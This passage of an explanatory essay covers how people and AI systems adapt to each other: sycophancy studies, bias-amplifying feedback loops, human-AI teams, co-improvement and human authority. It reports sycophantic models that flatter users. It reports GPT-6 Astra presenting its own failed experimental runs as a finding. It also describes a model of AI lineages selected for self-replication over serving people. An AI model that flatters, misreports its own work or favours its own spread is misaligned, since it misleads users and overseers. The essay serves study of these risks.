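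People's impressions sometimes diverge from what they learn. In Asher's experiment, people who received explanations or tutoring rated the feedback as clearly more effective than people who saw only the correct equation, but did not reliably learn more. In Buçinca's second experiment, participants with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, although tests showed no significant difference. But ratings and learning sometimes agree. The Socratic tutor, the only form of help in Asher's experiment that improved test scores, also received the best ratings. Developers therefore cannot tell from ratings alone when pleasant help and useful help differ.

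The clearest example is sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would benefit them. In a post from late 2025, the company says it trains Claude partly on people's preferences about how it should behave and partly on data based on the company's own view of Claude's ideal character. The character data can correct the preference data if the company's judgement is sound. The constitution's statements about reliance could affect Claude's behaviour in this way even if users would rate a more flattering assistant higher.

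To test the result, Anthropic had one Claude model play a user over dozens of messages and another grade the conversation. Its three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. Anthropic released a version of this test, called Petri, for others to run on any model. Anthropic's own results were less favourable when a model had to continue an older conversation in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10 percent of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, so the ideal figure is unknown.

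Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the trade-off remains. These tests also measure only what the AI writes. An assistant that is honest and never flatters could still do all of someone's work for them, which might make that person less capable.

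Training AI on a person's progress would address this more directly. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) generated several possible tutor replies for each point in a mathematics tutoring conversation. A model of the student predicted how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer from the student, and GPT-4o graded the replies against a list of good teaching practices. The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

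This looks only one step further ahead than a rating of the reply itself. A tutor could maximise the student's chance of a correct response by asking something trivial or nearly giving the answer away, which the teaching criteria are supposed to prevent. A better target would be the student's performance a week later, but that requires waiting a week for each result or predicting it with a simulated student, which may not forget, lose interest or copy answers as real students do.

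### Who should decide what kind of help people get?

A programmer who asks for a finished function and gets a guiding question has reason to be annoyed. An AI that withholds an answer to make an adult more capable is being paternalistic, because it overrides the person's choice for their own good. The person may have a deadline, know the material already, or have no interest in the skill. They also spend more time on the task, about two extra minutes per problem in Asher's experiment. Krzysztof Gajos, one of Buçinca's co-authors, told Harvard's engineering school that engineers "can optimize for human happiness". The objection is that engineers would then be deciding what happiness involves.

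The AI could ask whether someone wants to learn a skill or just get the work done. This respects their goal, but they may not know which kind of help serves it. "Students usually don't know what they don't know," Angel Chung, the doctoral student who developed the Python tutor, told The Hechinger Report. Most people who heard about the cover-letter experiment also predicted the wrong result. It is reasonable for users to choose the goal and for the AI to base its method on evidence about learning, as long as users can reject that method.

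Asking people what they want every time would be tiresome, so an assistant has to infer some goals. A programmer who gets an unwanted lesson loses a minute and can say so, but if the AI wrongly assumes that a trainee wants only the answer, nobody may notice until the trainee has to work alone. That is a reason to offer a hint when someone seems to be learning, with the full answer one click away. Inferences about personality deserve more caution. Buçinca and colleagues divided people at the median score on a four-question test, so two people with almost identical scores could receive quite different help.

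Letting users choose a mode in advance avoids much of this guesswork. A student could switch on a tutoring mode at the start of term, when they are thinking about the exam, and then not have to resist easy answers the night before a deadline. The user would be setting λ in the reward formula. But when Buçinca and colleagues offered advice on request, people with a high need for cognition opened it 52 percent of the time, and people with a low need for cognition only 21 percent. A choice of modes could therefore mainly help those who already like to think hard, while everyone else keeps the default. Some default is unavoidable, and people remain free to choose if they can see it and change it.

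An algorithm that withholds help without telling the user is harder to defend. Participants in the Harvard experiments could not tell whether they got no advice because the AI was wrong or because the algorithm was designed to make them practise. A short notice explaining why would let people object. Someone who knew that they got no advice because the AI had low confidence could also take more care over the decision.

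All of these replies assume that only the user is affected, but a trainee doctor's use of AI also affects patients. Even so, a hospital that requires trainees to make a diagnosis before they see the AI's needs evidence that the rule produces better doctors. It has less reason to apply the rule to a specialist who already catches the AI's mistakes.

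## Can people and AI systems make each other worse?

People and AI systems don't always improve by adapting to each other. A person who adjusts to an AI can pick up its errors along with its strengths, and an AI trained on people's answers learns the mistakes in those answers. Errors can therefore pass from people to an AI and back, and grow along the way.

### How a small human bias grew

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and then to other people, in experiments with 1,401 participants. First, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second per group and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network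 on these 5,000 answers. The network answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups, although only half of them were sadder.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If nothing in the faces predicted which label people chose, always answering "sad" would match 53 percent of the labels, while answering "sad" at random 53 percent of the time would match only 50.2 percent (0.53² + 0.47²). Training therefore favors always answering "sad." When Glickman and Sharot used random labels with the same 3-point lean, the network called every group sad. With accurate labels and the same lean, its bias stayed at 3 points.

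Another 50 people then did the task with the network. In each of 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Their initial answers rose from 51 percent "more sad" in the first 50 rounds to 61 percent in the last 50. Because they gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that round, the rise shows that they had become biased themselves.

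The bias did not grow when people replaced the network. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI and in 11 percent of disagreements with another person. Part of the difference came from whether they believed their partner was an AI. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants ended at 55 percent instead of 61.

The experiment covers one round of the feedback loop. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers to see whether the bias would keep growing, or tested how long the bias lasted.

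The same kind of learning can also help people. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their estimates were off by 13.5 points on average, compared with 15.0 before. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by 2 points. Relative to how much people varied, the two effects were about the same size. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so people may not notice when they are picking up an AI's bias.

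### An error that outlasted the AI

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in which medical students kept making an AI's mistake after they stopped using it. The 86 students diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health. All the students practised this rule first. Half then classified 60 samples with a simulated AI, which was correct on 50 of them but always wrong about samples with 40 percent dark cells, while the others worked alone. Finally, everyone classified 25 samples without AI.

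| | Had used the AI | Had worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 40-percent-dark samples, first phase | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40-percent-dark samples, after the AI was gone | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other samples, after the AI was gone | about 0% | 2% |
| Evenly split samples placed in the category the AI's error favoured | 76% | 39% |

The evenly split samples had no right answer and did not appear in the first phase, so the students extended the AI's mistake to cases it had never judged. Students who made more of these errors also rated the AI more helpful. Vicente and Matute earlier found the same kind of carry-over in the general population, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*.

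The AI group's slightly better results on the other samples may not be a separate benefit. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shifted threshold could explain both these results and the errors on the 40 percent samples. A student who came to treat anything above 35 percent dark cells as diseased would misjudge the 40 percent samples, but would find the 60 percent samples easier because they are now far from the threshold.

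Whether such training leaves people better or worse overall depends on how common the AI's blind spot is. At these error rates, the students lose 25 points on the affected samples and gain about 2 on the rest, so the training helps them overall only if the blind spot covers less than about 7 percent of cases. The students took the test right after training, and nobody told them which answers were right, though a real doctor would sometimes find out.

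### Sycophancy as a loop

An AI can also learn an error from the person it advises. If people rate agreement highly, training on their ratings makes the AI more agreeable. Its agreement then makes people more confident, so they have less reason to want an answer that disagrees with them.

There is evidence for the individual steps by which people and AI systems could make each other worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, these participants were also less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. Participants reported only their intention to return,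 but developers who train on preferences collect judgements of this kind.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how agreement can raise confidence even in a perfectly logical person. Suppose Iris is trying to discover a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers. The rule is "any rising numbers", but she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is "even numbers rising by two". The AI offers 8, 10, 12. If she takes this as a random pick from all sequences that fit the true rule, it might be five times more likely under her idea than under the alternative. One such example should then raise her confidence to 56 percent, a second to 86 and a third to 97. But the AI chose each example to fit her idea, so the examples give her no evidence that it is right. In the paper's experiment, examples chosen this way made people less likely to discover the rule and more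 confident in the wrong one. Random examples worked better because some contradicted what people expected.

Estimates of how often models show sycophancy vary widely because researchers define it differently. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in multi-turn conversations and recorded failure rates from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports at most 17.5 percent for each of eight closed models, and 30 to 40 percent for three families of open ones. Its rates also vary by subject, with 39 percent for education but 13 percent for health. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the arguments models gave for and against what a user was already inclined to do, and all 102 models gave more arguments in favour.

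That survey found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, which is evidence against a runaway loop in which training on approval makes models steadily more sycophantic. Developers may be limiting sycophancy by training against it, but correction can also go too far. When *FIGS* instructed the models to prioritise accuracy, they failed more often in conversations where the user deserved validation. For GPT-6-Astra, these failures rose from 1 to 16 percent.

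### Losing the knowledge that made the person useful

Even good advice can weaken a team if it makes the person think like the AI. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. The advice also reduced their unique human knowledge, defined in the paper as what people know and the AI does not.

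A worked example shows the harm this can do. An AI and a person judge 100 cases separately, and a second person decides whenever they disagree. The AI is right in 80 cases. At first, each person is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. After a year of seeing the AI's answers, each person is right in 95 percent of the cases the AI gets right but only 40 percent of those it gets wrong.

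| Out of 100 cases | At first | After a year of advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 80 | 80 |
| One person alone is right | 80 | 84 |
| AI's 20 errors that one person would get right | 16 | 8 |
| Team is right | 89.6 | 83.0 |

The team needs only one person to be right when the AI is right, but needs both when the AI is wrong. The chance that both people are right when the AI is wrong has fallen from 0.8² = 64 percent to 0.4² = 16 percent. Each person's accuracy has risen by four points, but the team's has fallen by more than six and is now lower than that of one person alone. A manager who tested only individuals would see the year's improvement but miss the team's decline.

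### From teams to populations

The same problem affects a crowd whose members consult one model. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) cites a theorem that explains why. For numerical estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates.

Consulting the same AI can make each person's guess more accurate but the average of their guesses less accurate. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14. The squared error of their average, 11, is 1, which equals their mean individual squared error (10) minus the variance of their guesses (9). After asking the AI, they guess 12 and 13. Their mean individual squared error falls to 6.5, but the variance falls to 0.25, so the squared error of their average rises to 6.25. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory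 building* (2026) notes that people's errors tend to scatter, while language models give more similar answers. It also cites experiments in fiction writing and product design in which AI made individuals more creative but the group's output less varied.

When a model also retrains on the crowd's choices, as recommenders do, errors can build up from one round to the next. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A system sends officers to the district with the most predicted crime, the officers record the crimes they find there, and those records go into the next prediction. If two districts have equal crime but start with 11 and 10 recorded offences, their records can diverge widely because officers find crimes where they are sent and none elsewhere. The system's predictions appear to come true while its estimates of crime across the city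 become less accurate. Ensign and colleagues corrected this by making a district less likely to receive officers as the crimes found there entered the system.

It is harder to establish how much such loops matter on real platforms. Researchers would need to know, for each round, what the system recommended, how users responded and when the company retrained it. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that existing data usually cover only users' choices, and that companies rarely release even those. They also cite a study which found that YouTube's recommender could contribute to political polarisation, but mainly through users' existing preferences.

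### Would AI that depends on people evolve to benefit them?

Over many generations of models, people influence which AI systems spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models mathematically whether this influence favours systems that benefit people. In the model, AI systems that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. Each running copy either serves people, which reduces its own replication, or puts all its resources into replicating. Copies whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, whether or not they intend to reproduce.

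Occasionally a shock, such as a hardware failure, hits the whole lineage at once, and its copies need restoring. People may restore them, preferably those that served people, and the lineage may have some capacity to restore itself. If people give no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation, *c* is the fraction of resources that helping costs, *s* is how accurately people direct their help to the helpful copies (0.5 is no better than chance), and *k* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it.

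The first term is the value of helping as insurance against shocks. If people restored only helpful copies and the lineage could not restore itself, a lineage with no helpful copies would die out at the first shock. The other two terms represent ways the lineage can survive without helpful copies. With invented values of *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, the formula gives the following shares.

| Accuracy of people's help (*s*) | Self-restoration relative to people's (*k*) | Share of helpful behaviour |
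|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0% |

Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make selection favour helpful AI. In the last row, the AI depends on people completely, but they restore too many unhelpful copies for helping to be an advantage. People who reward flattery as if it were help would have this effect. Rewards in normal times can do much more to favour helping than rescue after a shock can. If well-directed rewards fully offset the disadvantage of helping, selection favours helpful behaviour all the time.

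Lo and Zhao show that these conditions can weaken over time. AI lineages may get better at restoring themselves, or grow so numerous that each gets too little human help. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if some helpful behaviour persists, it may be too little to sustain the human population.

These results describe an imagined world and depend on Lo and Zhao's assumptions. They assume that self-directed AI activity harms people and that copies of one lineage act independently, though they also analyse the case where all copies act together. The share also depends on how long a generation is, because *p* and *c* are measured per generation. Today's developers deliberately choose much of an AI system's behaviour, so selection among lineages is only one influence on it. Lo and Zhao's model is most useful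 for identifying what to watch, namely how well people can tell helpful systems from others and how much AI still depends on people.

### What interrupts the loops

Feedback from outside the loop can stop an error from growing. When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on the true average of the faces instead of people's answers, its bias towards "sad" fell from 15 points to 1. A biopsy result could give a doctor the same kind of outside feedback. The feedback has to be independent of the prediction, so crimes recorded by officers who followed the system's predictions don't qualify. Some randomness helps because patrols sent at random would find crimes the system did not predict. In a theoretical study that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests, while random choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

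People can also protect their judgement by answering before they see the AI's answer. The participants who judged faces did this, but still became biased because they saw the network's answer afterwards. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined the stricter arrangement used in the worked example, where a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles disagreements. They combined answers from 10 existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. This arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice in every dataset, by 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

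The gain arose because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases and the independent second person supported its correct answers far more often than advised people accepted them. It did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 percent of the time, while people who received wrong advice that contradicted their first answer kept that answer 80 percent of the time. People who had never seen the AI's answers were already making many of the same mistakes. Keeping people away from the AI's answers should also stop them learning its errors, but these datasets cannot show that because they do not follow anyone over time.

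Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites evidence that extra advisers improve decisions most when their errors are unrelated, but warns that a majority can also pressure people into conforming. The quiz teams had this problem when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) considers letting people choose among different decision aids so that a crowd keeps its variety as its members become more accurate. Fügener and colleagues had some success personalising the AI's advice, which helped both individuals and the crowd.

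## How does mutual adaptation differ from full automation?

An organisation that worries about people and AI passing errors to each other can also stop involving people. Full automation ends the exchange and saves the time people would have spent checking the AI's work. The loss depends on whether those people were improving the result and whether the organisation had other reasons to involve them.

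### Three ways to plan a bus timetable

Suppose a town's bus company needs a new timetable every season. Amina has planned it for years, and the company now has an AI that can plan it too. They could plan it together, the AI could plan it alone, or the AI could plan it and Amina could approve it.

| | Mutual adaptation | Full automation | Automation with sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works | Amina and the AI draft and revise together | The AI | The AI drafts, and Amina reads the result |
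| Who learns | The AI learns which connections Amina protects, and she learns that it underestimates delays in rain | The AI, from data on punctuality and ticket sales | Mostly the AI, unless Amina examines the drafts closely |
| Who decides | Amina | The AI, within goals the company has set | Amina formally, but the AI in practice if she cannot judge the draft |
| What counts as success | The timetable is better than either would produce alone, and both plan better next season | Buses run on time at low cost | The timetable is good, and Amina catches the bad drafts |

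Sign-off can turn into either full automation or mutual adaptation. If Amina approves every draft, passengers get the same timetable as under full automation, but later, and the company can blame her for any mistakes. If she studies the drafts and the AI learns from her objections, the two are adapting to each other. The change can happen without anyone choosing it. As the drafts improve, Amina might correct forty departures one season, five the next, and none the season after that.

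In mutual adaptation, the AI can still do most of the work. Tong describes a framework by Ben Shneiderman, the critic of AI "teammates", that rates automation and human control separately, so a system can rate high on both. Tong's example is a digital camera, which measures the light and steadies the image by itself while the photographer controls the picture. Amina's AI could likewise calculate all 900 departures, then rearrange them around a last bus that she has fixed at 11.40 pm.

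### Four phases of delegation

Li, Yu and colleagues, who want human development to be a goal of co-evolution, divide AI use into four phases by how much people delegate. The table applies these phases to the bus company.

| Phase | What Amina might ask | What she does | Skill she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | How long does route 14 take at rush hour? | Plans the timetable herself | Critical thinking, to judge the answer |
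| Assistant | Draft the Sunday service for route 14 | Checks the draft and fits it into the whole | Expertise in evaluating such drafts |
| Executor | Replace the whole winter timetable | Supervises one AI that does the entire task | Awareness of what she does and doesn't understand while supervising |
| Organisation | Run our planning department | Sets rules for an AI that directs many others | Systems thinking, to set the rules before the AI starts |

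The assistant phase is closest to the mutual adaptation in the first table. When AI acts as an executor, people usually end up signing off on its work. The organisation phase is close to full automation, but people still govern the system.

The match is loose because the phases measure delegation, not learning. A chatbot that forgets every question is a tool, and using it involves no mutual adaptation. There is more adaptation when an executor remembers Amina's objections and she studies its plans. Li, Yu and colleagues describe the fourth phase as forward-looking. Of the papers they list by phase, 128 concern tools and assistants and 63 concern executors and organisations, so there is less research on arrangements where people delegate most.

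### Do teams beat the AI alone?

Older experiments suggest that when an AI is better than its human partner, human-AI teams usually don't beat the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average loss across 106 experiments, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the effects behind that loss in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team compared with the human alone | +0.64 |
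| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 |
| Team compared with the better partner, when that was the human | +0.46 |
| Team compared with the better partner, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

On a test where scores vary by about 10 points, the last figure is a loss of about 5 points. The type of task also mattered, along with which partner was stronger. Tong notes that teams did worse mainly when making judgements and decisions, and did better when creating content.

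Medical studies show much the same pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to judge the case first. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, the law tends to favour making clinicians judge first, although senior clinicians gain almost nothing from advice given this way. Answering first may protect a doctor's judgement over the years, but these studies suggest that it makes the AI less helpful in the meantime.

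*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, most of which reported benefits for teams. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task. A hospital that compares doctors who use AI with doctors who don't may find a clear benefit, even if the AI would have done better alone.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doctors with access to GPT-4 barely outscored doctors without it on diagnostic reasoning (a median of 76 percent versus 74), even though GPT-4 alone scored 92. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined later studies of this kind and found that teams did not consistently beat the AI alone. In the three studies that measured time, working with AI did not save time overall.

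Some human-AI combinations outperform both partners. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which mixed groups diagnosed most accurately because people and AI systems made systematically different errors. The participants diagnosed written cases rather than patients. The quiz teams also did better than any of the AIs they consulted.

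Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive mathematical conditions under which such gains are possible. Like the two ratios used to measure reliance, these conditions depend on how often each partner corrects the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a dominance trap, in which an AI with a large advantage discourages people from correcting it. Doctors in such a team may still be able to recognise some of the AI's errors but no longer correct them.

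Campagner and colleagues also discuss "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict every week that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. Similarly, Amina might know that a bridge will close in March when the AI doesn't. She loses that advantage once the company gives the AI access to the council's roadworks notices, even if the model is no more capable than before.

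A team that is more accurate than the AI alone may still not be an improvement. One rule that Campagner and colleagues analyse gives a positive diagnosis only if the doctor and the AI both call the case positive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI correctly diagnoses about 90 percent of the sick patients and 90 percent of the healthy ones, the doctor correctly diagnoses about 80 percent of each, and their errors are unrelated. The AI alone misses 1 sick patient and raises 99 false alarms, so it is right 90 percent of the time. The combined rule raises only about 20 false alarms and is right almost 98 percent of the time, more often than either partner, but it misses about 3 sick patients, so the sick patients would have been better off with the AI alone.

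### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess is a well-known case in which the human contribution shrank. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov recalled in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

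People still added a lot at that stage. Kasparov's essay also describes a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs. Human-computer teams beat even the strongest programs playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. They defeated grandmasters because they were better at directing their programs.

By 2017, a program playing without human help had reportedly won an event of this kind. That is only one tournament, and later evidence is hard to interpret. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, most games between top players now end in draws, so a person who still contributes something has few chances to show it.

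Other work may not follow the same course as chess. A chess program has complete information about the board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what it means to win, so there are no relevant facts that a person could notice and the program would miss. Chess is a better guide to tasks like calculating bus departures than to deciding whom the buses should serve.

### The case for co-improvement

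Weston and Foerster compare teamwork with full automation in AI research. They describe self-improving AI as a system that would do its own research and learning with no person involved. Under co-improvement, people and AI would work together at every stage, from choosing a problem to designing experiments and analysing errors. Developers would build tests of these collaborative skills and train AI to do well on them, as they already do for coding. Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to bring faster discoveries, more chances to steer the research, and AI that serves people better.

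Their argument for speed is partly historical. Major advances in AI have often combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the AlexNet neural network on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Researchers went down many dead ends before finding these combinations, so a better search should bring the next one sooner. People and AI can also combine their strengths, which currently differ.

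That argument may hold for only a limited time. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work at human speed, including 10 hours for choosing a direction and interpreting the results. In a team, a person does those 10 hours of work and always chooses well, while the AI does the other 90 at some multiple of human speed. An AI working alone does everything at its own speed, but half its attempts fail, so it needs two attempts on average.

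| AI's speed compared with a person's | Hours for the team | Hours for the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 100 | 200 |
| 5 times as fast | 28 | 40 |
| 10 times as fast | 19 | 20 |
| 20 times as fast | 14.5 | 10 |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 | 2 |

Once the AI is more than 11 times as fast, the person slows the project down, even though they still have better judgement. The team would keep its lead for longer if failed attempts cost money or did harm, which the example ignores. People could also make fewer, broader decisions, and they could not approve everything anyway. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) says that Anthropic's AI agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026. At one per second, a person would need more than thirty years to approve them all.

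The claim about steering is more convincing, because a person involved throughout can redirect the work before it is finished. Weston and Foerster warn that a system told to "solve AI" on its own may pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs. Human involvement can also help with smaller failures. When the research organisation Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, the model limited response length so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, recognised the mistake because they knew how such an experiment should work. Steering therefore depends on researchers continuing to learn. This is a goal of co-improvement, but Weston and Foerster do not show how to guarantee it.

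Their third claim is that co-improvement will lead to safer AI that benefits people. For example, an AI with superhuman ability in machine-learning theory might help researchers build AI that is provably safe. But an AI working alone might find the same proof, so the example mainly supports building capable AI rather than collaborating with it. The researchers could still learn more by collaborating. Whether anyone else benefits depends partly on whether the researchers publish what they learn. Weston and Foerster favour open research, with limits where it could cause harm, and note that some industrial labs are becoming less open.

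Competition could push laboratories to remove people from research even if everyone would prefer to keep them. In the example, a laboratory whose AI is 20 times as fast as a person finishes in 14.5 hours with people and 10 hours without them. A laboratory that keeps its researchers involved for safety would fall behind a rival that does not. An agreement between developers could prevent this, but only if each could check that the others were complying.

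Weston and Foerster also accept that co-improvement, if it succeeds, will produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They are therefore proposing a different way to reach self-improving AI, in which people guide each step and learn along the way. Their first two claims are then in tension, because faster progress leaves less time for steering. Their long-term vision, in which people always remain a necessary part of decisions, also becomes harder to defend. Once a system can improve itself, its research no longer needs people, so they would have to be necessary for some other reason.

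### How far automation had gone by late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own models do. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

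To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. An AI may misjudge its own contribution, and the estimate could miss work that leaves few written records, such as a conversation about which project to drop. Still, the estimated rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is large enough to suggest a real change.

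Epoch AI graded models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, by asking whether the work would be acceptable from an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. They had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

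In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Leading on benchmarks therefore did not guarantee acceptable work.

The findings from Anthropic and Epoch are compatible, because a model can lead a task under supervision and still produce work that the supervisor has to correct. The two organisations also do different work. In Epoch's tests, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, and an AI company has a lot of coding to do. Together, the results place much of AI research somewhere between collaboration and sign-off.

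Forecasts of how long this will last differ widely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, depicts AI overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027. It assumes that AI will speed up the research that produces its successors, so the scenario's timeline depends largely on whether AI can do the open-ended parts of that research in addition to the coding.

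Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They also argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is in real work, which fits Epoch's results.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many people will keep their roles for longer than AI's abilities alone would suggest, because institutions change slowly. But that doesn't show that these people improve the work. A bus company might keep Amina for ten years because nobody has rewritten its procedures, even if her corrections have made the timetable worse since the second year.

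### Better results and the right to decide

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can often improve their decisions just by always following a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why, ethical and legal considerations aside, a person should be involved at all. A person may be involved because they improve the result or because they have a right to decide, and these may be different people.

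The first reason usually weakens as AI improves, though it may be hard to tell from average performance when it no longer applies. Suppose Amina's sign-off costs the bus company £200 per timetable in delays and unnecessary changes, but she catches the one draft in 500 that contains a £200,000 mistake. This saves an average of £400 per timetable, so her check is worth the cost even if it makes most timetables slightly worse. If only one draft in 2,000 contains such a mistake, she saves £100 and the company would do better without her check. Greater capability alone would not justify dropping the check, since a more capable AI could still make rare and expensive mistakes.

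The right to decide does not depend on who is more accurate. An AI might recommend cancelling an early bus that takes nine people to a hospital so that its driver can relieve an overcrowded school route. It may predict the consequences of both options better than anyone in the town. But the residents disagree about how much the nine journeys matter compared with the pupils' comfort, and better predictions will not settle that. Even if the residents choose badly, they have a claim to decide because they have to live with the result and pay for it.

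This claim does not protect Amina's job, because the right belongs to the residents and the council they elect. They could set the priorities and leave the timetable to the AI. Having Amina sign off the timetable would not give the residents a say. Similarly, a patient's right to choose a treatment does not entitle a doctor to replace a more accurate diagnosis with the doctor's own. Companies that promise to keep "a human in the loop" may satisfy neither reason for involving a person if that person cannot improve the result and does not represent the people it affects.

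Even some researchers who want AI to help shape human values think people should decide. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and advanced AI develop shared values together, under oversight that leaves the final decisions to people. But an AI that influences what people value also influences what they decide, as with Nadia, whose assistant kept telling her that its letters sounded more professional.

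A right to decide includes the right to delegate. People still play chess, although programs play it better, because they want to play. Few residents want to calculate bus departures. The council could let the AI control the whole network for five years without giving up its right to decide, as long as the council could end the arrangement early. To do that, the council would need to notice that something was wrong and have another way to run the buses. Both become harder if nobody in the town has planned a timetable since Amina left.

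## What keeps human authority effective as AI does more of the work?

People have effective authority over an AI when they can, in practice, understand, change or stop what it does. A council that can end the contract for its AI has a formal right to decide how the town's buses run, but it may not be able to use that right.

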